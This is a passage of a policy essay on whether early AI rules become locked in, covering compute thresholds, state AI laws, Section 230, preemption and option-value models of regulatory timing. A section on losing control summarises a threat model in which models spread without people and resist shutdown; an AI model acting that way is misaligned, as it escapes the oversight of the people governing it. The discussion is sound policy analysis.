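Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An operation here is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. Developers can estimate the total with a common formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, the small pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, roughly a third of the order's limit.

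The drafters meant the 10^26 figure to apply only until the Commerce Department defined which models the order covered. The order also told the department to keep that definition up to date. No model on the market had reached 10^26 when the order was issued. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), the first to pass it was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Trump had already revoked the order by then.

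State legislators had already copied the 10^26 threshold. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have used it, together with a training cost of more than $100 million, to decide which models needed safety plans and a way to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which uses the same threshold and has applied since 1 January 2026. Center Forward (2026) summarises the law's duties as publishing risk assessments and safety disclosures, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. The strictest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

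New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as first passed, had a slightly different definition that included a minimum training cost and covered distilled models (smaller models that learn from the output of larger ones). In March 2026 legislators removed both features and adopted California's wording. Illinois used the same threshold in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, and added a requirement that independent auditors check developers' safety practices. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes the three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey thinks required transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

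The Great American AI Act, a federal bill drafted in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would adopt the same definition nationally and override many state laws. That month, OpenAI also proposed a federal framework based on state laws. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI rules elsewhere in the country and abroad.

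EU negotiators settled on a lower figure, 10^25 operations, in December 2023. The AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model above that level poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties to assess and reduce danger. The 400-billion-parameter model in the example would therefore face these duties in Europe but fall outside the American laws. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

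The EU's threshold is easier to update. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. California's law only requires a state department to reassess the definition every year and send recommendations to the legislature, which would have to pass a bill to change the number. New York and Illinois also wrote the figure into statute. Biden's order, from which the states copied the number, had included a power to revise it.

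That power would be useful, because the threshold is becoming a worse fit in two ways. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A category meant for a handful of models could therefore grow very large, although California's revenue test would still exempt many of their developers from the strictest duties. At the same time, *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) points out that leading labs have already trained sophisticated models with less computation than earlier ones took. Newer models also do much of their computing while answering questions, which the threshold doesn't count.

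The Center for Data Innovation concludes that these definitions have no strong technical basis. This criticism is fair for the exact numbers but less so for the use of compute itself. A developer can estimate training compute before a model exists but can test the model's abilities only afterwards. LawAI, a legal research group, considers compute an excellent first filter if lawmakers combine it with capability tests and name a well-informed body to keep it current. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) doubts that updating will be easy and suggests regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models instead of the models themselves. California's revenue test already partly does this.

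The threshold is the best candidate for lock-in among the early AI rules. A shared definition, like a technical standard, becomes more useful as more states adopt it. A developer that has worked out which of its models count in California can reuse the answer in New York and Illinois, and New York gave up its own version to make this possible. If one state later moved to a better measure, companies would have to apply two tests, so each state has a reason to wait for the others. But switching would cost little compared with redesigning a reactor, since few companies are involved and they need no new equipment. No state has yet tried and failed to change the number. For now the threshold is a spreading convention, and keeping it may do little harm as long as lawmakers can add other tests beside it.

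Colorado's 2024 Act did not spread in this way. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it, so few companies or officials outside Colorado had a reason to defend the original wording. A rule that several governments have copied can also remain in force elsewhere after the original is repealed, as the threshold did when Trump revoked Biden's order.

### Which kinds of rule gave way

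Executive actions were the easiest to undo because a new administration could reverse them without Congress. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months and the chip rule lasted four. The statutes were harder to remove. Neither Colorado nor the EU simply repealed its law, and both needed long negotiations to change it. Approaching start dates forced lawmakers in both places to return to the subject when they might otherwise have lost interest.

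Duties that had already begun to apply mostly stayed. The EU kept its bans and added to them, and it left its rules on general-purpose AI alone. California's SB 53 is still in force. The main exception is a European duty, in effect since February 2025, that required companies to ensure their staff understood AI well enough. The Omnibus reduced this to taking measures to support their learning. The surviving duties might have lasted because they were lighter, whenever they began. Lawmakers had given the heaviest duties the latest start dates, so companies had both more time and more reason to fight them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework* finds a similar pattern among state bills on the most powerful models, where the heaviest failed and more moderate ones became law.

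The famous cases may also be unrepresentative of AI rules in general. Dunne reports that American states enacted almost 150 AI-related laws in 2025, and most of them drew less attention than Colorado's. If Freitas-Groff is right that attention fades, these obscure laws should last longer than Colorado's. Nobody has yet published a count of how many have changed.

Two or three years is a very short record. Statutes are most vulnerable in their first ten years, so a burst of early changes would be normal even for laws that later become almost impossible to remove. Lawmakers have loosened some rules, but they have also proposed stricter ones. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California put forward proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

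The most important limitation is that the biggest reversals came before the rules took effect. Some companies had spent money preparing for Colorado's Act and for Europe's high-risk duties, but hardly anyone was earning money from them. No rejected applicant had yet used the Colorado Act to challenge a decision, and Europe still had few assessors qualified to check high-risk systems. Coate and Morris's model would predict weak resistance to change in these conditions. Illinois's audit requirement may be a better test, because auditors who come to depend on the fees will have a reason to defend it that nobody had in Colorado.

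## What becomes hard to change while governments wait

A government that waits to regulate AI may find it harder to do so later, although people who favour waiting often say that nothing is lost, since it can still pass a law next year. Most of the proposals that narrowly failed in the referendums Freitas-Groff studied were still not in force a century later, which casts doubt on that argument. Even if a government does return to a subject, a rule it could once have made easily may have become very difficult to introduce, or may no longer work.

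### Customers, investors and missing data

Suppose a hospital replaces most of its records staff with an AI system. If the government banned the system in the first month, the hospital would lose a contract. Three years later, with the staff gone and the old procedures forgotten, the same ban would leave it unable to keep its records. This is the entrenchment that Collingridge described. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists such dependence among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and adds that people may also grow fond of AI assistants and companions. Barnett acknowledges that the public could instead turn against AI if it takes jobs or criminals misuse it.

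Investors also plan around the rules they expect. Companies are building data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. A limit on training would have cost them little before construction began, but afterwards it would reduce the value of buildings and chips they have already paid for. By Coate and Morris's reasoning, they would now pay more to prevent the limit. Governments often respond to such opposition by exempting whatever already exists, and the exemption covers more the longer they wait. The EU made such an exemption for high-risk systems on sale before its new deadlines.

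The Collingridge dilemma rests on the assumption that people learn about a technology as it spreads, but they learn much less if nobody collects the information. A government with no AI regulator has no inspectors gaining experience, and companies with no duty to report can keep their test results private. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained in 2025 that Congress had made very little progress on AI legislation and that the Trump administration had removed officials who enforced existing laws against dominant companies. It also objected that the American and British AI safety institutes had developed testing standards with companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic. Working with companies may be the fastest way for a new agency to learn, but a legislature that waited five years while relying on this cooperation would know mainly what the companies had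 chosen to share. A duty to report incidents, like the one in California's SB 53, avoids much of this problem at low cost.

### The argument that governments could lose control

Dependence, investment and ignorance make rules harder to impose later, but a determined government could still do it. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI, argues that some restraints could become practically impossible even if governments agreed they were necessary.

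Barnett considers an international ban on training models above a compute threshold. Governments would move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips as they left the factory. They would also restrict research that makes powerful models cheaper to train, and inspect one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models. Barnett identifies 15 developments that could defeat such a ban and judges how reversible each would be.

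| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI that need less training; creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of models that can operate and spread without people |
| Difficult to reverse | Existing chips that governments can't find; new chip factories they can't track; training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research; public dependence and support; a less favourable balance of power between countries |
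| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Efficient training methods show how the problem grows. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years:

compute needed = compute needed today ÷ *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

Barnett cites estimates of *g* that range from 3 to 60. At 3, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^24 in four years. At 60, the requirement would fall that far in about thirteen months. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and they cannot make a method secret again once someone has published it.

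A finished model is even harder to control. Training a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A company that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival government that no copy remained. Barnett therefore thinks restraint has to come before anyone trains such a model.

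There is good evidence for much of this. Researchers have measured the efficiency gains, though their estimates differ widely, and companies keep publishing ways to train models across distant sites. The number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. Some of the evidence is more reassuring, as Barnett accepts. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips, and new ways of making chips have usually taken decades to mature.

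The predictions about dangerous models are more speculative. Nobody has shown that companies will soon train a model capable of catastrophe, or that one could spread on its own and survive attempts to shut it down. The reversibility ratings are Barnett's own judgements. Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before a company trains it. The paper concludes that governments should act early because a clear signal may come too late.

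There are serious objections to that conclusion. Not knowing when the point of no return will come is a reason to act early at any date, so it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend now. Barnett's proposals are fairly cheap: track chips, keep their production concentrated, develop monitoring technology, require companies to report what their models can do, and talk to China. But these measures mostly protect against developments in the lower two rows of the table. Researchers would keep improving training methods and companies would keep building stronger models until governments restricted them directly, which Barnett does not ask for yet. The measures might give governments more time without keeping the option open permanently.

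Most regulation doesn't depend on finding every chip. Barnett concedes that the proposals matter less to governments that rely on liability or on reports from companies. A state could require human review of hiring decisions in 2035 whatever had happened to the chip supply. In a crisis, governments also sometimes accept measures they would have refused earlier. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust.

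These replies limit Barnett's argument to a few kinds of rule, but it is convincing for those. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, a government that bans further distribution still cannot get the copies back.

### Thirty years of Section 230

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory message, partly because it moderated its message boards. An earlier ruling had cleared a rival that did not moderate. Together, the rulings gave companies a reason to leave everything up. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. It also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. A year later the Supreme Court struck down the Act's main restrictions on indecent material, but Section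 230 survived.

Congress granted online services Section 230 immunity when few people used the web and social media did not yet exist. A statement from the Office of Senator Dick Durbin, *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), describes the aim as letting young companies grow without fear of lawsuits. Those companies grew into services that publish vast numbers of posts without checking them first. By the time many politicians wanted to change the law, search engines, review sites and social networks had been designed around it.

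Bills to repeal Section 230 have repeatedly failed. The *Section 230 Legislation Tracker* (Vinals Musquera, Hickey and colleagues, 2025) lists bills from four successive Congresses, and those from the first three (2019 to 2024) are no longer pending. *What Has Congress Been Doing on Section 230?* (Vinals Musquera and Brennen, 2025) reports ten more proposals to amend or repeal the section in the first months of 2025. In one, Durbin tried to attach a full repeal to a bill on fentanyl, but the Senate did not adopt his proposal.

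Three more recent bills would end the section on different dates:

| Bill | Sponsor | When Section 230 would end |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act | Representative Harriet Hageman | 31 December 2026, unless Congress renewed it |
| Sunset Section 230 Act | Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin, with eight others | Two years after the bill became law |
| PROTECT Act | Representative Jimmy Patronis | Immediately |

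Hageman's bill made no progress after its introduction in December 2025, according to congress.wiki's *Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act*. The Senate Commerce Committee, which has the Graham and Durbin bill, held a hearing on Section 230 in March 2026. But Medill News Service reported that year that the Graham and Durbin bill had not reached the Senate floor, and that one of its sponsors, Richard Blumenthal, thought a separate children's safety bill had better prospects. Meta was lobbying to add immunity from child-harm lawsuits to the children's safety bill, according to *Meta lobbies Congress for immunity from lawsuits alleging online harm to children* (Mion, 2026). Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

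Congress has managed to narrow Section 230's protection. In 2018 it removed immunity for some content related to sex trafficking, and in May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent. Courts have gone further, in another case of drift. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability but does not make companies immune from being sued. More than 3,000 lawsuits against social media companies can now proceed. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, objects that the law's main value was in ending weak cases early, before legal costs pushed websites into deleting lawful posts.

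Defenders say Section 230 has lasted because it works. The digital rights group EFF, in *On Its 30th Birthday, Section 230 Remains The Lynchpin For Users' Speech* (2026), calls it the best available way to protect online speech. If platforms were liable for every post, they would have to check each one before publishing it. If they had only a duty to act reasonably, they would still delete lawful posts to avoid going to court. Many small companies could not afford the lawyers, so repeal might strengthen the large companies that its supporters want to weaken. EFF also complains that the repeal bills don't specify what should replace the section.

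This last complaint suggests another reason the law has survived. Democrats mostly object that platforms leave up harmful material, and Republicans that they take down conservative opinions. A majority could dislike Section 230 and still never agree on a replacement, and many legislators would be nervous about returning to the confused law of 1995. The Graham and Durbin bill tries to overcome this by ending the immunity if nobody reaches a deal. Section 230 may therefore be a success, a case of lock-in, or some of both. Either way, sparing the industry from liability didn't keep Congress's options open, because later Congresses have found that choice very hard to revisit.

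### Laws that stop states from regulating

Section 230 also bars state-law claims that conflict with it. This is an example of preemption, in which the law of a higher level of government displaces state or local law. California can write its own AI law if Congress passes none, but if Congress forbids state AI laws, California has to wait until Congress lifts the ban. A bill to do that would face every veto point that protects other federal statutes.

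In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Republicans looked for another way to pass similar language that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), and in December Trump issued an executive order instead. The order, which may have influenced Colorado's retreat, set up a team in the Justice Department whose only task is to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off some broadband funding to states with laws the administration considers "onerous".

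Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes later attempts to override state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC objected that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, as it had objected to Trump's order.

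The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan, would preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, part of a second California law on marking AI content, and the safety laws for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois. It would replace some of these with federal duties. Large developers would have to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

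The draft set federal rules for companies, but its critics objected mainly that states could not go further. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said the draft would turn a minimum standard into a "federal ceiling". If the federal rules missed a danger in how companies build models, states would have to wait up to three years to deal with it.

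The time limit makes the proposal easier to reverse than a permanent ban. Preemption stops a state from enforcing its law but does not repeal it, so California could in principle enforce its rules again after the three years. But Congress could also extend the limit. In 1998 it barred states for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access, to protect a young industry. It kept renewing the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

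On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, rules for companies that use AI, or protections for children. In November, Trahan proposed changing the bill to "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws stand. For example, if the federal law required an audit every two years, a state could still require one every year.

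By early December 2026, none of these proposals had become a federal statute. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before then. Trump's order remains in force, but a later president could revoke it without Congress.

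### Late rules that worked

Governments have sometimes successfully regulated entrenched industries. Americans had been buying mass-produced cars for more than half a century when Congress passed the first national car safety law in 1966. By then more than a million people had died on American roads. The first standards applied to cars built from January 1968. Deaths per mile driven have since fallen by about three-quarters, though safer roads, better medicine and stricter drink-driving laws also helped. The federal road safety agency estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 lives since 1960, including more than 27,000 in 2012.

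Even after 1966, progress was slow. Carmakers had to fit seat belts from 1968, but no state required adults to wear them until New York did in 1984, and front airbags became compulsory in all new cars only in the late 1990s. The same estimate gives some idea of how much harm the delay did. A simple lap belt was available long before the government required one, and thousands of people a year died in crashes that belts might have let them survive.

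Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, and the next year several workers died of lead poisoning at plants that made the additive. In 1926 a government committee decided that there were no good grounds for a ban but called for further study. For about forty years, companies that profited from lead paid for most of that research. The government began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to meet new pollution limits. It banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990.

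The phase-out protected younger children, but it came too late for several earlier generations and could not undo the harm to them. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had been exposed to harmful levels of lead in early childhood, and that the population had lost 824 million IQ points in total because of lead.

Both reforms were possible because old products wear out and a fairly small number of companies make the new ones. Neither reform required people to give up driving. By the 1960s many Americans lived in suburbs where they could hardly do without a car, and safety standards did not change that.

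AI that runs on a company's own servers may be easier to regulate late than cars were. The company can change the model for all its customers at once, while a new car standard takes many years to reach most of the cars on the road. A legislature could wait ten years and still impose an effective testing rule on such services, although it could not undo the harm of those ten years. The same rule would do little about models that people had already downloaded.

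## Whether regulating early is less reversible than waiting

People who want governments to wait can accept that some rules come too late, but they think regulating too early is usually the worse mistake. They argue that a government regulating a young technology will probably get the details wrong, and that removing a bad rule is harder than adding a missing one. They conclude that a government in doubt should wait.

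### The argument for waiting

In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, an essay for the legal website Lawfare, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) warn that early AI laws can become "sticky statutes". Companies adapt to a new law, compliance specialists come to depend on it, and inertia keeps it in place even if it is poorly designed. They conclude that "doing nothing may be the best option of all". In the meantime, they would rely on the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. A court can already hold a company liable if its chatbot defames someone or its self-driving car has a defective design.

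Joshua Levine's *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the products that nobody develops because a rule discourages them, a loss that is easy to overlook. Levine warns that impulsive regulation "can have enormous opportunity costs" and wants states to find out how existing law applies to AI before they write more laws.

There is good evidence that early drafters miss things. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, point out that the EU's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, ran to more than 100 pages without mentioning large language models, the technology behind chatbots. American state laws from about the same time dealt with undisclosed bots and AI in job interviews. But a gap in a law doesn't necessarily make it harmful. An Illinois act of 2019 requires employers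 to get consent before they use AI to assess video interviews. It doesn't cover chatbots, but it doesn't stop legislators from passing another law that does. EU lawmakers filled the gap in their draft before they adopted the AI Act in 2024.

Some early rules become irrelevant. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on how to govern AI under uncertainty, cites the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. A law like that wastes effort but can't do much further damage.

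Rules that push a technology in the wrong direction are a more serious problem. Bryan and Teodoridis give the example of nuclear power. By 1962, they write, the Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for proven reactor types, which held back alternatives such as molten salt reactors. Light water reactors already had a lead for other reasons, so regulation was probably only part of why the alternatives fell behind.

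Mistaken rules can last. Dickinson and Frazier cite California's 1975 flammability standard for furniture, which manufacturers met across the country by adding chemicals that may be toxic. California did not drop the standard's open-flame test until 2013. The referendum evidence also suggests that most policies last once they pass, although governments have so far changed AI laws quite easily.

The weakest part of the argument for waiting is the claim that governments can add a missing rule more easily than they can remove a bad one. Dickinson and Frazier give several reasons why statutes persist, but most of those reasons apply equally to the absence of a statute. Companies also form expectations and business models around not being regulated, as online services did under Section 230. In the referendums Freitas-Groff studied, states reversed rejections more often than adoptions, which slightly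 supports the claim, but most results of both kinds lasted.

Existing law makes waiting less dangerous. If courts can already award damages for a defective AI product, companies have a reason to be careful before any AI statute exists. But a court can act only after someone suffers harm, works out who caused it and sues a company that can afford to pay. This process works better for a car crash than for a slow effect on millions of people, or a disaster whose damages exceed any company's assets.

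### Option value on both sides

Since the 1970s, economists have studied when it is worth keeping a choice open. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people who expect to learn more should be more reluctant to do something irreversible than they would be if they compared only average costs and benefits.

Suppose a dam in a valley would be worth 100. Keeping the valley wild is worth either 60 or 120, with equal chances, so 90 on average, and building looks better. But if the government will learn the true value in a year, it can wait, build the dam if the valley proves to be worth 60, and leave the valley alone if it proves to be worth 120. On average, that plan is worth:

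(100 + 120) ÷ 2 = 110

Waiting is better if a year's delay costs less than 10. When the irreversible act is damage to the environment, the reasoning supports early protection.

In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998; journal version 2000), Pindyck points out that environmental protection can be irreversible too. If a power company installs equipment to clean its smoke, it can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. This sunk cost is a reason to delay the policy. But pollution can also stay in the air or destroy a forest, which is a reason to act sooner, because acting now has what Pindyck calls a "sunk benefit".

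One of Pindyck's examples shows how much the sunk cost can matter. A $2 billion policy would permanently end emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton does $20 of harm a year for as long as it remains, and that figure may rise or fall unpredictably. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would value the avoided harm at $2.5 billion, a net gain of $0.5 billion, and support the policy. But the option to adopt it later is worth $0.78 billion, more than the net gain, so the government should wait. It should act only when the annual harm reaches $32 a ton, twice the threshold if the future were certain. If the harm were twice as volatile, the threshold would be almost $60.

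In that example, 2% of the pollutant disappears each year. If none of it disappeared, the threshold under Pindyck's formula would be about $21, because each ton avoided would prevent more harm.

The example also assumes that the government can never revise the policy or recover any of its cost, and Pindyck concedes that ruling out revision is extreme. The result can change if the policy costs less to abandon. Pindyck describes work by the economist Charles Kolstad on pollution that never disappears. In that work, the prospect of learning faster is a reason to pollute less at first if cutting emissions involves no sunk cost. If some of the cost is sunk, that prospect can favor either more or less pollution at first.

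Option value therefore supports waiting when a rule would force companies to make large investments they can't recover, and early action when the harm would be harder to repair than the rule would be to abandon.

### Two models of AI adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a powerful technology that may turn out to be dangerous. In their model, each industry can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new one is dangerous, a disaster will eventually reveal it, and some of the industries that have switched will be unable to go back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely it is that one is coming. An industry should switch once its yearly gain is greater than:

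chance of a disaster that year × chance of being unable to switch back × resulting loss

To illustrate their model, Acemoglu and Lensman put the chance that the technology is dangerous at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They assume that if it is dangerous, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology would then be unable to abandon it, and the yearly damage would be one to five times what an industry produces. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt the new one fully. Under these assumptions, even the safest industry should wait about 18 years before switching, when the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen to about 9%.

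If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A more capable technology would do more damage in the wrong hands, so faster progress is a reason for more caution. But in industries where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

Companies left alone would adopt the technology too quickly because other people would bear part of the harm, so Acemoglu and Lensman support early restrictions on its most dangerous uses. However, the government in their model can lift a restriction as soon as the evidence allows, even though industries may be unable to abandon the technology. Acting early would look less attractive if legislatures kept restrictions for decades after the danger had passed.

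The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024) challenges this in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Laboratory tests work well for drugs and many physical products, but they are much less informative about how students will study once they have AI tutors, or how a new social media algorithm will change people's behaviour over several years. If people can discover harms in these areas only by using AI, they may learn very little by waiting.

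A small example shows how Gans's model works. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and there is a 26% chance that it also does damage of 4 in each. Full adoption in the first period has an expected result of:

1 − 0.26 × 4 = −0.04

Full adoption loses only 0.04 on average in the first period, and people learn from it whether AI is harmful. If they can switch back, they will keep AI only if it is safe, so the second period is worth 0.74 on average and full adoption is clearly better than never trying AI. If they can't switch back, full adoption loses an average of 0.04 in the second period too. They would then do better to start with about half of the possible uses. That halves their chance of discovering a harm early, but it also halves the damage they would be stuck with, and the expected gain over both periods is about 0.14.

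The table shows how the chance to learn between the two periods changes the best amount of early adoption in Gans's model.

| How people learn about harm | If they can switch back | If they cannot switch back |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | More adoption | Less if they expect AI to do more good than harm, possibly more if they expect the reverse |
| By testing it in a laboratory | No change | Less if they expect AI to do more good than harm, otherwise no change |

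Which model fits better depends on the harm. A laboratory can test whether an AI system helps people make a biological weapon, and nobody should wait to learn that from real use. The effect of AI on jobs is much closer to Gans's case, in which the evidence comes from widespread use. But a government learns little from widespread use unless somebody records what goes wrong, and Gans assumes that evidence of harm reaches the people who decide.

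### A simple comparison

Neither model includes the difficulty of repealing a rule, but the following illustration does, using invented numbers. A government must decide whether to regulate before it knows if a suspected harm is real. The evidence arrives a year later, and the government then tries to correct any mistake.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the harm is real |
| *d* | Yearly damage if the harm is real and there is no rule, after subtracting what the rule would cost |
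| *c* | Yearly cost of a rule that proves unnecessary |
| *T* | Years after the evidence arrives for each year before it |
| *r* | Chance that the government then repeals an unnecessary rule |
| *a* | Chance that the government then adopts a necessary rule |

If the government waits and the harm is real, people suffer the damage for one year. With probability 1 − *a*, the government then fails to act and they suffer it for another *T* years. The expected loss from waiting is:

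*p* × *d* × (1 + (1 − *a*)*T*)

If the government regulates and the harm is not real, companies bear an unnecessary cost for one year, and with probability 1 − *r* for another *T* years. The expected loss from regulating early is:

(1 − *p*) × *c* × (1 + (1 − *r*)*T*)

Early regulation is better when the expected loss from waiting is larger than the expected loss from regulating early. The table assumes a 20% chance that the harm is real and a *T* of 10. It shows how large the yearly damage must be, relative to the yearly cost of the rule, for early regulation to be better.

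| Chance of repealing an unnecessary rule (*r*) | Chance of adopting a necessary rule (*a*) | Regulate early if *d* is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 4*c* |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 4*c* |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 5.1*c* |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 7.2*c* |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.2*c* |

When *r* and *a* are equal, the threshold is 4*c* however sticky policy is, because stickiness makes both mistakes worse in the same proportion. The persistence of bad rules is therefore a reason to wait only if they are harder to remove than missing rules are to add. If *r* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.6, the damage has to be 7.2 times the cost of the rule to justify regulating early. Swapping the two values lowers that threshold to 2.2 times the cost.

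Freitas-Groff's referendums give rough values for *r* and *a*. After a century, about 20% of the narrow winners were no longer in force and about 40% of the narrow losers had become policy, which would give a threshold of 5.1*c*. These are poor estimates because nobody sorted the measures into necessary and unnecessary ones, but they suggest that the difference in stickiness is only a modest argument for waiting.

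The chance that the harm is real, *p*, usually matters more than the difference in stickiness. With *r* at 0.2 and *a* at 0.6, the difference in stickiness can at most double the threshold, however long *T* is. When *r* and *a* are equal, the threshold is 4*c* if *p* is 20%, 9*c* if it is 10%, and *c* if it is 50%. Two people who agree about how long laws last may therefore still disagree about early regulation, because one of them thinks the harm is more likely.

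The values also vary by type of rule. For example, *a* is close to zero for a ban on distributing a model that people have already downloaded, but not for a requirement that humans review hiring decisions. An expiry date in a law would raise *r*.

### What the comparison leaves out

The illustration treats harm as a steady yearly loss that stops when a rule arrives. Some people fear AI because they expect a single catastrophe that no later rule could repair. Suppose the rule costs $1 billion a year, the ordinary damage is $4 billion a year, *r* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.6. The expected loss is $7.2 billion from regulating early and $4 billion from waiting, so waiting is better. Now suppose that, if the harm is real, there is also a 2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster before the evidence arrives. That adds:

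0.2 × 0.02 × $1,000 billion = $4 billion

The expected loss from waiting rises to $8 billion, and early regulation becomes the better choice if the rule would prevent the disaster.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, use similar reasoning to argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. They rely on a version of the precautionary principle under which governments should not postpone preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty if delay could have irreversible consequences. Winter and Bullock reply that regulation can also have catastrophic costs. An advanced AI system might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and restrictions in democracies might not stop research in authoritarian states. Levine similarly warns that a rule could delay a life-saving treatment. The possible losses from regulating can therefore be as large as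 those from waiting. A small chance of an enormous loss doesn't determine which is better unless there is some reason to think that loss is more likely with the rule or without it.

A rule adopted late may also fail to work. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares AI to an epidemic. Closing a border can keep a disease out while officials still know little about it, but achieves much less once the disease has spread. If AI harms spread this way, a government that waits for better evidence may act too late for its rule to do much good. So *a* should stand for the chance that the government adopts a necessary rule in time for it to work.

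The illustration also assumes that the evidence arrives after a year whatever the government does. But a strict ban can prevent people from ever finding out that it was unnecessary. If nobody may use AI to diagnose patients, no hospital can show that it would have been safe, and *r* stays low. The victims of an unregulated product are also often easier to notice than the absence of a product that a rule kept off the market. This is probably the best reason to think that unnecessary bans are harder to correct than missing ones. But some harms also stay hidden for a long time, as those of leaded petrol did.

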